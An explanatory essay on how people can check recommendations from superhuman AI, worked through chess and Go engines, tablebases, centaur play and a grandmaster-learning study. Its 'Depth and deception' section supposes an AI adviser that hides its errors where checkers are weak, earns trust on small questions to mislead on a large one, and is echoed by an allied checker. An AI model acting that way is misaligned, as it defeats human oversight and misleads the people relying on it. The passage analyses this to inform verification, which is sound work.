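# Can people verify the recommendations of superhuman AI?

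## What does it mean to check advice from a system stronger than oneself?

Chess programs have played better than the best humans since the late 1990s, and professional players now use them to prepare their games. Sometimes a program recommends a move that a grandmaster (a player with the highest title in chess) would have dismissed, and the grandmaster has to decide whether to play it.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a chess position in which a grandmaster missed the plan chosen by AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. White's pieces are active on the kingside, the right half of the board from White's point of view, and most players would continue there by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to White's first rank so that it can move to the other side of the board.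 According to Schut and colleagues, no other plan keeps White's advantage. The grandmaster, who had a fixed amount of time for the position, took the pawn.

Suppose a player meets this position in a form of chess that permits computer help, and the program recommends the queen move. The player can step through the line, the sequence of moves and replies that the program expects, which has eight moves for White and seven for Black. The line ends before checkmate, in a new position that the program judges better for White, and the player would need to check that judgment too. The program found this line by searching far more continuations than a person could replay.

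A recommendation is any output a person could act on, such as a move, a proof, a forecast or a research plan. Verifying or checking a recommendation means finding out whether it is sound before relying on it, and a check can be complete or partial. The ground truth is the correct answer, against which people would judge the recommendation if they knew it. The queen move has a ground truth even if nobody knows it, because chess is a bounded domain, meaning one with fixed rules, a finite set of moves and an agreed final result. Research strategy and public policy are open-ended domains, which have no complete set of rules and no agreed measure of success, and people may dispute what would count as a right answer.

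A superhuman system performs a given task better overall than the best human experts, but it can still give bad individual answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives an example from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine of superhuman strength. In a position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's winning chances at 68% and recommended a rook move. Once that move was made, Leela's estimate fell to 0%, because the move allowed White to force mate. A player therefore cannot assume that a recommended move is right just because the engine is stronger. As Fluri and colleagues point out, people can easily test a chess engine over whole games by seeing whether it wins, but they cannot determine the ground truth for its single moves.

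### Four things a person can check

Goldman (2001) considered a version of this problem in *Experts*, which asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their competence (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Interests and biases raise a separate difficulty, discussed below. The other four can be used to check a machine's advice, with track records split into single results and long-run reliability.

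One way to check advice is to wait for the outcome. Many claims that only experts can assess today will later be easy for anyone to check. Goldman's example is a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Few people can say now whether it will happen, but anyone there that day will know. However, the outcome arrives after the decision. It can also be a misleading test of a single recommendation, since a player may choose the best move and still lose the game to a blunder twenty moves later.

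If a person can confirm the premises of an argument and see that they support the conclusion, the argument justifies the recommendation directly, whoever offered it. An argument may be easier to follow than to find, although this is not guaranteed outside games. If the person cannot follow the argument, they have only what Goldman calls indirect justification, which means watching how an expert handles objections and inferring how much the expert probably knows. This evidence is weaker, and Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of knowledge because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too.

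A long record of correct answers can establish that an adviser is reliable, even to someone with no idea how it works. Luck is an implausible explanation when each question has thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands. Goldman thinks such a record may be the novice's best evidence. But a 95% success rate does not show which of the adviser's recommendations are wrong, and it applies to a new question only if that question resembles the old ones.

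**The verdict of another checker.** A second engine or a colleague can catch what the first person missed, provided the second opinion does not merely echo the adviser. Goldman's illustration is a guru with devoted followers: their agreement adds nothing to the guru's word, however many they are. He puts the condition in terms of probability. Let H be the claim that the recommendation is right. The second checker's agreement is evidence for H only if

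P(checker agrees | adviser recommends, H true) > P(checker agrees | adviser recommends, H false).

Suppose an adviser is right 95% of the time, so the odds that any one recommendation is good are 19 to 1. If a second engine endorses 90% of the good recommendations and 30% of the bad ones, its agreement triples those odds to 57 to 1, a probability of about 98%. If the second engine instead copies the adviser's tendencies and endorses 90% of good and bad recommendations alike, its agreement leaves the odds at 19 to 1.

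### False acceptance and false rejection

A checker can err by accepting a wrong recommendation (false acceptance) or by rejecting a right one (false rejection). These errors occur at very different rates when the adviser is strong.

Suppose again that the adviser is right 95% of the time. A person checks every recommendation, catches 60% of the errors and wrongly rejects 10% of the good advice. Over 1,000 recommendations this gives:

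| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Advice is wrong | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

Of the 875 accepted recommendations, 20 are wrong, so checking cuts the error rate in the advice people accept from 5% to about 2.3%. But only 30 of the 125 rejections, or 24%, are justified. When this checker objects, the adviser is still right about three times in four, because most of the advice is good and the tenth of it that the checker wrongly rejects outnumbers the errors it catches.

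Much depends on what the person does after rejecting an answer. If each question has exactly one right answer and the person substitutes their own whenever they reject the adviser's, they replace 95 right answers with wrong ones and have a chance to correct the other 30. Even if they correct all 30, they finish with 885 right answers, while someone who followed the adviser blindly would have 950. In chess, several moves may be equally good, so a player who rejects a good move may still play another good one. But the player's own move would have to be sound in more than 95 of the 125 disputed positions (76%) to do better than following the adviser blindly.

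As the adviser becomes more accurate, a smaller share of the checker's rejections are justified. With the same checker, 72% of rejections are justified when the adviser is right 70% of the time, half when it is right about 86% of the time, and fewer than 6% when it is right 99% of the time. These figures assume that the checker's rates of rejecting right and wrong advice stay the same. That assumption is generous to the checker, because a stronger adviser's errors are probably harder to spot.

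The rejections are still useful. The 125 rejected recommendations contain 30 of the 50 errors, so they are good candidates for a longer search or a second opinion. Where doing nothing is an option, a person could also refuse all 125. That gives up 95 good recommendations to avoid 30 bad ones, which is worthwhile if a bad one does more than about three times as much harm as a good one does good. A doctor considering a risky treatment might accept that trade, but a chess player can't because the rules require a move.

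People in experiments tend to reject AI advice too often. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets in which people chose between two answers, such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or whether a news headline was true, with advice from AI systems that were right 77% of the time. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, which happened in 21% of all cases, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, in 13% of cases, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. Per 1,000 cases, those rates imply roughly 139 false rejections and 26 false acceptances. People ended up right in about 175 of the 340 disputed cases. Always switching to the AI's answer would have made them right in 210 on average, even though these systems were far weaker than the adviser in the worked example.

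Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory, a standard account of how people tell signals from noise, to separate two faults that such figures don't distinguish. The first is poor discrimination, which means people cannot tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The second is a general reluctance to take advice, whatever its quality. Better checking would fix the first, while the second needs only a change of habit, at least where the adviser is known to be more accurate. In a test on fake hotel reviews, the program was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, and people would have done better just by accepting more of its advice.

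A person may reasonably overrule an adviser when they know something the adviser does not. The standard example in the psychology of prediction is a broken leg. A statistical formula forecasts whether someone will go to the cinema, and an observer who notices the person's broken leg can correct the forecast. Dawes and colleagues compared clinicians' judgments with statistical formulas. According to an account of their work on the website CogSci Summaries, such corrections are possible, but overall accuracy was higher when the judge relied on the formula alone. Clinicians left to themselves "identify too many 'exceptions'". A sensible rule would be to overrule only on the basis of a specific fact that the adviser demonstrably lacked. A feeling that the move looks wrong does not meet that standard, and most of the grandmaster's evidence is that feeling.

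Human correction once improved the play of chess programs. Shoresh (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, describes the "freestyle" tournaments of 2005 to 2008, in which teams of a human and a program, known as centaurs, outperformed both the best humans and the best machines playing alone. The players reported that they could identify where they were better than their program, although it was already superhuman. That advantage depended on the engines available then. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, reports that as engines improved, people had fewer chances to improve the machine's choice but could still make it worse. The survey also notes that a person who plays better with an engine than without one has gained from the engine, but the team must also beat the engine alone to show that the person contributed anything.

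### Depth and deception

So far the adviser has been honest, meaning that its recommendations are its best attempt at the right answer. AlphaZero's queen move is hard to check only because the reasoning behind it runs further than a person can follow. An honest adviser makes errors where its own abilities fall short. Those errors may be hard to see, but nothing has selected them for that, so the share of past errors that people caught is a fair guide to the share they will catch in future.

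An adviser that may be trying to mislead poses a different problem, even if its advice is no deeper, because it can place its errors where the checker is weak. Suppose the adviser in the earlier example still gives 50 bad recommendations out of 1,000, but picks them so that the checker catches only 10%. The checker then accepts 45 bad recommendations and 855 good ones, so 5% of the accepted advice is bad, the same as with no check. The checker is as careful as before, but it now rejects good and bad advice at the same rate, so its objections give no information about which advice is bad.

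A deceptive adviser can also undermine the other kinds of evidence. It can build a good record on unimportant questions, then use the trust it has gained to mislead people on an important one. It can choose reasons because they are persuasive, and a second checker with the same aims will agree with it. Outcomes remain the most reliable evidence, but only for people who can wait for them, and the prospect of being found out may not deter an adviser that needs to mislead them only once.

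The interests and biases on Goldman's list belong here. He argues that if exactly one of two experts has a reason to lie, that is a good ground for trusting the other. He adds that interests can also distort sincere opinions, and cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies, a gap that could have arisen without anyone lying. Sincere bias doesn't fit neatly under either depth or deception, because the adviser believes its own advice but its errors lean in one direction. A checker who treats those errors as random will underestimate them.

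Often a person cannot tell which of these situations they are in. Guerrero points out in *Living with Ignorance* that someone can lack good grounds to trust an expert's sincerity without having good grounds to distrust it. A high score on past questions gives such a person evidence of the adviser's competence, but not of whether the adviser will use that competence on their behalf.

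## How can a person check a chess or Go move that rests on deep search?

AlphaZero's queen retreat is hard to check because of how chess engines choose moves. From the current position, an engine generates the legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers to those replies. These moves form a tree, and each path through the tree is called a line. The engine cannot follow every line to the end of the game, so it stops partway and applies an evaluation function, which turns a position into a score. Many engines give the score in pawns, so +1 means that White's advantage is worth about one extra pawn, and −1 means the same for Black.

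The engine then works back from those scores. Suppose White can choose between moves A and B, and the engine looks only one reply ahead. After A, Black has two replies, which lead to scores of +2 and −1. After B, the two replies lead to +0.5 and +0.3. Black will choose whichever reply is worse for White, so A is worth −1 and B is worth +0.3, and the engine recommends B. In a deeper tree, the engine repeats this step at every level, taking the highest score where White is to move and the lowest where Black is. It shows the user a move, a score and the main line, which is the sequence of moves that results if both sides always choose the best move for them according to these scores. Here the main line is B and the reply that leads to +0.3, so it doesn't show the reply to A that leads to −1.

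An engine can skip much of the tree without changing its answer. Once it has found that B guarantees +0.3 and that one reply to A leads to −1, it can ignore every other reply to A. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning. Conventional engines such as Stockfish also skip moves that merely look poor, which is riskier. Even so, a machine examines more than 10 million positions per turn, compared with about 100 for a grandmaster, according to *When machines take over* (Anicker, 2025), a sociological study of professional chess.

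AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero search more selectively. A neural network estimates two things about a position: who is likely to win, and how promising each legal move is. The search then makes many passes down the tree. At each position it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average result of the passes so far that went through move a. P(a) is the probability the network assigned to the move in advance, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves in the position, and c is a constant that controls how much the search explores. After its last pass, the program plays the move it has tried most often. Anicker reports that Leela outperformed the best conventional engine in 2019 while calculating about a thousandth as many moves per minute. However, such a selective search can't guarantee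 that the chosen move is sound, because it may rarely or never try a strong reply with a very low P(a).

### What the main line leaves out

White can force a win if there is a first move after which White can answer every Black reply, turn after turn, until White wins. To confirm that White can force a win, a person needs only one good White move at each turn, which the engine can supply, but they have to cover every Black reply.

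A chess win that is ten half-moves deep consists of five moves by White and five replies by Black. A common estimate is that a player in the middle of a game has about 35 legal moves. If White's move in each position is already chosen, Black's five replies create 35^5, or roughly 52.5 million, lines, and the main line is one of them. A person who checked one line per second without sleeping would need about 20 months to check them all.

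| Black's legal replies each time | Lines to check over five replies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 32 |
| 5 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 100,000 |
| 35 | 52,521,875 |

People can verify forcing combinations in chess by hand because the opponent has few replies to consider. A check to the king often leaves only two or three legal replies. If there are two replies to each of five moves, there are only 32 lines, which a club player can work through in an evening. The combination ends in checkmate or the win of a piece, which anyone who knows the rules can recognise.

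A quiet positional move makes no immediate threat, so Black keeps the full range of replies. AlphaZero's line after the queen retreat has seven Black moves. At 35 possible replies each, that makes about 64 billion lines, and someone still has to judge the positions where they end. A strong player would dismiss most of those replies at a glance, but only by relying on the same judgment that led the grandmaster to overlook the queen retreat.

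Confirming that a move is the best one takes more work than confirming that it achieves a certain result. The checker must also show that White can't do better with any other move, which requires one adequate Black answer to every White alternative. At ten half-moves, this adds almost another 52.5 million lines. The total of about 105 million is far smaller than the 2.8 quadrillion lines in the full tree, which is why pruning helps engines so much, but it is still too many for a person to check by hand.

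Refuting a recommended move can take far less work than confirming it. One Black reply that the proposed White moves can't meet is enough to refute the line, and the checker can ignore all the others. A player short of time might therefore do better to look for such a reply where the recommendation seems weakest than to replay the main line and find each move reasonable.

### Testing a move with the engine's help

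A player would most naturally ask an engine what is wrong with their own move. The grandmaster who wanted to take the pawn could enter the capture and look at the strongest reply. If the refutation is short and forcing, such as one that wins the queen in three moves, the player can check it all and drop the idea with good reason. Often, though, the engine shows another long quiet line and a slightly lower score, such as +0.2 instead of +0.8. The player then knows how the engine ranks the two moves but has gained no independent reason to agree. Even a complete refutation of the player's move doesn't show that the engine's choice is sound.

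A person can also play the recommended line forward and have the engine search again from each new position. An engine that stops after a certain number of half-moves cannot detect anything that happens later. This is called the horizon effect. Each half-move played along the line lets the new search reach one half-move further into the game.

*The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) gives an example from a tournament in which players could use any computer help. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, could either move a rook to a4, leading to an equal endgame, or continue the attack with a queen check on h4. Several engines scored the check at or near zero, which means a draw. Günes trusted them and moved the rook. The check was winning, but only because of a rook sacrifice whose benefit came about ten moves later. When testers entered the check and the next three obvious half-moves, Stockfish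 took about 30 seconds to find the sacrifice and give Black an advantage of more than a pawn. After another 30 seconds, the advantage was over two pawns.

A different engine might also have saved Günes. In Nickel's tests from the original position, on the same computer, Stockfish needed three minutes to find the queen check, Rybka five, Komodo about seven and Fritz eleven. Houdini took 80 minutes to rate it even slightly above other moves. Günes's opponent was running Komodo during the game and saw the danger in the three and a half minutes that Günes spent on his move.

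Disagreement between engines is a useful sign that a position needs more time. Agreement is weaker evidence because the engines may not be independent, the same problem Goldman raised about a guru's followers. Nickel suspected that Houdini, Stockfish and a private engine in the tournament were all built on two earlier programs, Rybka and Fruit, and engines with a shared origin may well make the same mistakes. Letting one engine play both sides of a position many times has a similar weakness, because the two sides are equally strong and overlook the same things.

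### Positions with known answers

For positions with few pieces, a player can consult an endgame tablebase instead of relying on an evaluation. A tablebase stores the exact result of every position with a given set of pieces. A program builds it backwards, listing every checkmate, then every position from which one side can give checkmate in one move, then every position in which all of the defender's moves lead to one of those, and so on until it can add no more. Any position still without a result is a draw.

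This structure makes a tablebase unusually easy to audit. If the table lists a position as mate in 40 for White, then some legal White move must lead to a position listed as lost for Black in 39 more moves, and no White move may lead to a faster mate. Anyone can check this by looking up the positions one half-move ahead. The entries for those positions need the same check, and so on down to the checkmates, so only a computer can confirm the whole chain. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof reports that the complete set for seven pieces, including the two kings, covers about 424 trillion positions and takes up 18.4 terabytes.

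Tablebases have settled arguments that human analysts could not. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, Black had exactly one move that held the draw, a bishop move into the corner of the board. Lichess' *Op1*, which describes a partial tablebase for eight pieces, says that it took about thirty years to establish this convincingly. A person can now check it by looking up the position. The partial tablebase covers only 1.3% of eight-piece positions, but about half of the eight-piece endings that arise in real games. Lichess does not expect a complete eight-piece tablebase soon, and even that would leave out positions with more pieces, up to the 32 at the start of a game.

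The longest known forced mate with seven pieces takes 549 moves. White starts with a queen and a pawn against a rook, a bishop and a knight. After six moves the pawn promotes, best to a knight instead of the usual queen, and more than 500 moves of manoeuvring follow. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) confirms the figure but includes an objection from Marc Bourzutschky, a physicist who computes these tables. He considers such mate counts inflated because they include promotions and captures on the way to the hard part, and he prefers to count the moves until the pieces on the board change. By that measure, he and Yakov Konoval had found a win of 517 moves in 2006. The seven-piece set that revoof describes was made with another author's program, and its longest win is also 517 moves (1,034 half-moves). This agreement is good evidence that the tables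 are right.

Nobody can explain the moves. Chessdom wrote that there was surely no way for a human to win a related position, where one side loses in 545 moves, against a modern program without the tablebase. The chess writer Tim Krabbé said that a grandmaster understands similar wins, which a computer found in 1991, no better than someone who learned the game yesterday. A player who consults the tablebase can therefore be certain that a move is correct without knowing its purpose. There may be no plan, or none short enough for a person to remember, and the only justification may be the complete list of replies.

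Even this certainty depends on the exact rules. In ordinary tournament play either side can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so the 549-move win would be a draw. A player has to know whether the table was computed under the same rules as their game.

### Move 37

Go players had no tablebase to consult when AlphaGo, DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaZero, played its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, on 10 March 2016. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines to surround territory. With its 37th move AlphaGo, as Black, placed a stone diagonally against one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. According to *Move 37* by letranconghung, this looked wrong because players had learned over centuries that the third and fourth lines are the efficient places to claim territory. They considered the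 fifth too high for territory and too low for influence over the centre.

One commentator on the live broadcast thought the move was a mistake. Fan Hui, the European champion, said he had never seen a human play it. He had lost five games to AlphaGo the previous October and then advised its developers. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), written during the match, reports that several of AlphaGo's moves in that game surprised the experts. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (Bailey, 2017) reports that Lee spent 15 minutes on his reply. AlphaGo won the game and later the match.

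AlphaGo estimated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose move 37, according to a Google Arts & Culture exhibit about the match. The estimate came from the part of AlphaGo that predicted human play and steered the search towards moves people were likely to make, as P(a) does in the formula above. AlphaGo chose the move despite its low starting probability because the continuations it searched came out well. The estimate measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was, although people sometimes cite it as a measure of brilliance. Many terrible moves are equally unlikely to appear in an expert's game, so the evidence that move 37 was good has to come from elsewhere.

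Checking the move line by line was hopeless, because Lee had up to 324 empty points for his reply, and confirming a claim over just five of his replies would have meant checking about 3.4 trillion lines. Fan Hui said that after about ten seconds he saw how the new stone worked together with the 18 black stones already on the board. That is evidence for the move, since he could now give reasons where he had none before. But he had spent months with the program and knew how strong it was, and an expert in that position might also find a purpose in a bad move.

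AlphaGo's win is weak evidence about move 37, as game results generally are about any single move. Yet the move's reputation rests mostly on that win and on what experts came to see in it. Stronger programs could now compare move 37 with the alternatives. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo* reports that modern analysis finds mistakes and inefficient moves in the games an earlier version of AlphaGo played against Fan Hui. A favourable evaluation of move 37 by a stronger program would be better evidence than the win, but it wouldn't be proof, because nobody has solved Go on a full-size board.

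### What people add to the engine's choice

Teams of humans and computers, known as centaurs, dominated freestyle chess tournaments between 2005 and 2008. Contestants could use computers, books, friends or grandmasters. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs' US ratings were 1685 and 1381, ordinary club level, while grandmasters are typically rated above 2500.

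The two players described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, from experience or from the engines' suggestions, and divided the lines between them. When either found something strong, they looked at it together and compared the engines' scores. They had also studied how each engine evaluated certain types of position, and believed they could see consequences beyond its search depth. At move 23 of the decisive game, almost every engine ranked a quiet pawn move first. They played a queen move instead, because it would force Black to misplace his queen before advancing his central pawns. They won, but that doesn't show the queen move was better, since the engines' choice might have won as well.

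Later results were less clear. ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* reports that the second of the eight tournaments went to a team running Hydra, a powerful multiprocessor machine, and it is unclear how much of the team's play came from people. Nickel's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* reports that an engine on 32 processors finished ahead of the human teams in the qualifier for the sixth. Centaurs then took the top four places in the final, according to Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. In 2014, Nickel's answer to whether centaurs had been better in those years was "yes, but...". They were better particularly when they knew their opponents in advance and could prepare openings for them.

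By 2014 the centaurs' lead over engines had narrowed. After 18 of the 29 rounds of that year's tournament, centaurs had played 96 games against engines running alone and scored 55.7%, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses. They played 54 of those games as White, which has a small advantage because it moves first. Weighting the two colours equally lowers their score to about 54.4%. If people added nothing, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance in roughly one in eight samples of this size. Centaurs and the private engine, which ran on especially powerful hardware, each won four of their 30 games against each other.

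It is also unclear how much of the advantage came from judging moves. Some of the contributions on Nickel's list require chess knowledge, such as choosing between moves that the engine scores equally. Others are closer to managing the search, such as deciding how long to run it, which line to examine more deeply and which programs to compare. Twenty of the centaurs' 24 wins came with White, and Nickel concluded that their advantage came mainly from exploiting the opening. The Günes game shows that managing the search can matter, since a one-minute search from further down the right line would have found the win.

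According to Anicker, by 2017 people could no longer improve on an engine's choice of move. This is a general claim about chess rather than a match result, and recent competitive results don't test it well. The best place to look is correspondence chess, where players may use engines and take days over a move. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, by a player who competed before engines took over, reports that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with twelve more wins than losses. A contributor to the forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* pointed out that in the 32nd championship, which ended in 2022, only the last-placed player won or lost more than two games. Engines now defend so well that nearly every game is drawn, so players may be adding nothing, or they may be finding slightly better moves that don't change the result.

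Simulation avoids part of that problem. Shoresh paired Leela with Maia, a program trained to imitate human play at the level of a strong club player. Neither searched ahead, and a third program chose between their moves whenever they disagreed. Against the same opponent, Maia alone scored 40% and a weak version of Leela alone scored 35%. The team scored 48% to 50% when a conventional engine chose between their moves, and 54% when a network trained for that task chose. The gain over Leela alone was small with a somewhat stronger version of Leela and disappeared with even stronger versions.

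The weaker partner still sometimes suggested the better move. Shoresh also tested an idealised chooser that played out both moves to the end of the game before picking one, and it considerably improved even the most unequal teams. It chose the weaker player's move in only a few positions, and neither of the realistic choosers could identify those positions. A person at the board can't use this method, because it requires knowing in advance how the opponent will reply.

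## Can experts come to understand moves that first look wrong to them?

A player who can't check a surprising move at the board may still learn what makes such moves work by studying many of them. Fan Hui seems to have come to understand move 37, but he was one expert looking at one move. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this more rigorously in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the journal version of the study that described AlphaZero's queen retreat. They extracted ideas from AlphaZero that seemed to be missing from human games and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

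### Finding an idea inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero's neural network processes a position in layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Schut and colleagues assumed that a chess concept corresponds to a direction v in this space. If a position has activations z, multiplying the matching entries of v and z and adding the results gives a score, v·z, for how strongly the position shows the concept. For example, if v = (0, 2, 0) and z = (1, 3, 0), the score is 6.

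To find v without deciding in advance what it should mean, the researchers used AlphaZero's search. They took the line that AlphaZero preferred in a position and a clearly worse line from the same search tree, and required that

v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t) at every step t,

where z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the activations t half-moves into the preferred and the worse line. If the point of a plan is to make the pieces more active, the preferred line should show more piece activity all the way along. For plans that prevent something, the inequality points the other way. Comparisons with other worse lines, which branch off later, help to exclude directions that fit by accident. Among the vectors that satisfy all the conditions, the researchers chose the one whose entries have the smallest total size, ignoring signs. This makes most entries zero, so the direction is sparse. (As written, v = 0 would satisfy every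 condition, so a working version has to demand some minimum gap.)

Most directions found this way are of little use because they capture familiar ideas or quirks of a single position. Schut and colleagues focused on positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the other. The ideas that separate two such strong versions are probably ones AlphaZero learned late in training.

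The researchers next filtered the concepts by whether they could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same earlier version on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

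To test for novelty, Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network. From each set they extracted basic directions, and they measured how well combinations of k of these could reproduce v:

novelty = (error using human directions) − (error using AlphaZero directions).

They kept a concept only if this number was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original concepts passed both filters.

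A high novelty score means that the idea is rare in human games. People may still be able to understand it, and it could be wrong. The student network passed its test by agreeing with AlphaZero more often, so an error that AlphaZero made in all the training positions could pass too.

### The test on four grandmasters

The researchers turned each surviving concept into puzzles, using positions that illustrated it and AlphaZero's move as the solution. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts in three phases. In the first, they solved four puzzles per concept. In the second, they studied the same puzzles together with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. Each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles in all, but only about 24 to 32 different ones, because the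 second phase repeated the first.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16. The journal version lists 15 puzzles but still reports a gain of 6 percentage points, so one of its figures is probably wrong. By the journal's counts, the four grandmasters together went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51.

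In one puzzle, the grandmaster had to find White's ninth move and chose 9.Be3, which develops a bishop to e3 and helps to control the centre. AlphaZero played 9.Bg5. Black can drive the bishop away by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. This gives the same position as 9.Be3, with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

In AlphaZero's line, Black castles, moving the king to that side of the board. White's knight captures on d4, a pawn recaptures, and White's queen takes the pawn. Black then moves a knight to g4, which exposes the queen to attack from a bishop. White takes the knight instead of saving the queen. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop takes that bishop. White has given up a queen, which players value at 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. According to Schut and colleagues, White still has the better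 position, because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. If the pawn were still on h7, White would be losing.

A player can test this explanation by setting up the final position twice, once with the pawn on h6 and once with it on h7, and having a different engine evaluate both. If the evaluations hardly differ, the explanation is wrong. The comparison leaves out Black's other options, though, and Black doesn't have to advance the pawn at all.

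A second puzzle on the same concept looks different. White makes a quiet queen move, and several moves later sacrifices a pawn from beside its own king to gain space. Schut and colleagues say it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. Their method finds examples of a concept without describing it, and they warn that their own descriptions may miss part of it. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4. If that improvement is real, an expert can learn to apply an idea that nobody has fully put into words.

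### Did the grandmasters learn to check AlphaZero's moves?

The statistical evidence for an improvement is weaker than the published standard error suggests. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how much the average could vary by chance) of 0.12. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. If each concept counts as one measurement, whole-number changes with that pattern and average must have a standard error of at least about 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than seven. That still favours a real improvement, but the researchers are right to call the study a proof of concept.

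The study also had no control group. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster might look harder for odd, quiet moves in every position. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but reply that players at this level already routinely search for ideas that aren't obvious. That is plausible, but they could have tested it by showing other grandmasters AlphaZero's moves from unrelated positions, a comparison they did make for the student networks.

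A larger problem is that answers were scored as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's. One grandmaster disputed a move scored as correct, according to the preprint by Schut and colleagues. Without a standard independent of AlphaZero, the scores can't show whether the grandmaster or AlphaZero was right.

Predicting an adviser is a different skill from checking it, and one can improve while the other gets worse. In an invented example, a player before training chooses the program's move in 25% of the positions where it is sound and 5% of those where it is a mistake, so the player's agreement multiplies the odds that the move is sound by five. After training, those rates rise to 47% and 40%. The player now agrees with the program about twice as often, but agreement multiplies the odds by less than 1.2. The player has become more like Goldman's follower of a guru. The real grandmasters may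 have improved at both skills, but their scores would be the same either way.

Testing whether grandmasters learned to check AlphaZero's moves, rather than just predict them, would require positions in which its move is known to be wrong, for instance because a much longer search or a tablebase refutes it. If grandmasters who had studied AlphaZero's ideas still rejected those moves, but accepted more of its good ones than before, they would have learned something about checking. The published experiment only asked them to find moves that AlphaZero had chosen.

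Their comments suggest more than imitation. One grandmaster explained that the quiet queen move in the second puzzle stops a black knight from reaching a strong square, protects a pawn and prepares the later sacrifice. Another player could check each claim on the board. But the grandmaster had already seen AlphaZero's line, so these reasons are open to the same doubt as Fan Hui's reasons for move 37.

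### Go players after AlphaGo

The evidence from Go covers many more players, and years instead of hours. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, summarises the main studies. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of players' decisions was fairly stable until a free engine of AlphaGo's type appeared in early 2017. Decision quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more. According to *Computers and chess masters*, Shin and colleagues also found something close to a control group in the Korean army, where Go players had no access to the engine and did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

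Shin and colleagues (2023) found that human play became more novel after the new programs arrived, and that more novel decisions tended to be better. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* calls the increase in opening innovation between 2018 and 2021 remarkable. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* notes that the changes look subtler against the game's long history, so the new openings may be less foreign than they first seemed.

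These results are strong evidence that people learned from the engines, but they don't show what people learned. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that since 2017 human moves have matched those of an AlphaGo-like program much more often, and suggests that players copy the program's solutions and pass them on. But players who had improved would match a strong engine more often even without copying it. A move that no person had played before may also be copied, because the player may have seen it in an engine first. Shin and colleagues used a superhuman program to judge the quality of moves, so their measure has the same limitation as the chess scores.

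### Human concepts inside a chess network

People usually try to explain a move using concepts they already know, such as control of the centre or the safety of the king. Some of these concepts match something inside the programs. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that researchers could accurately read many human concepts from AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without any human games.

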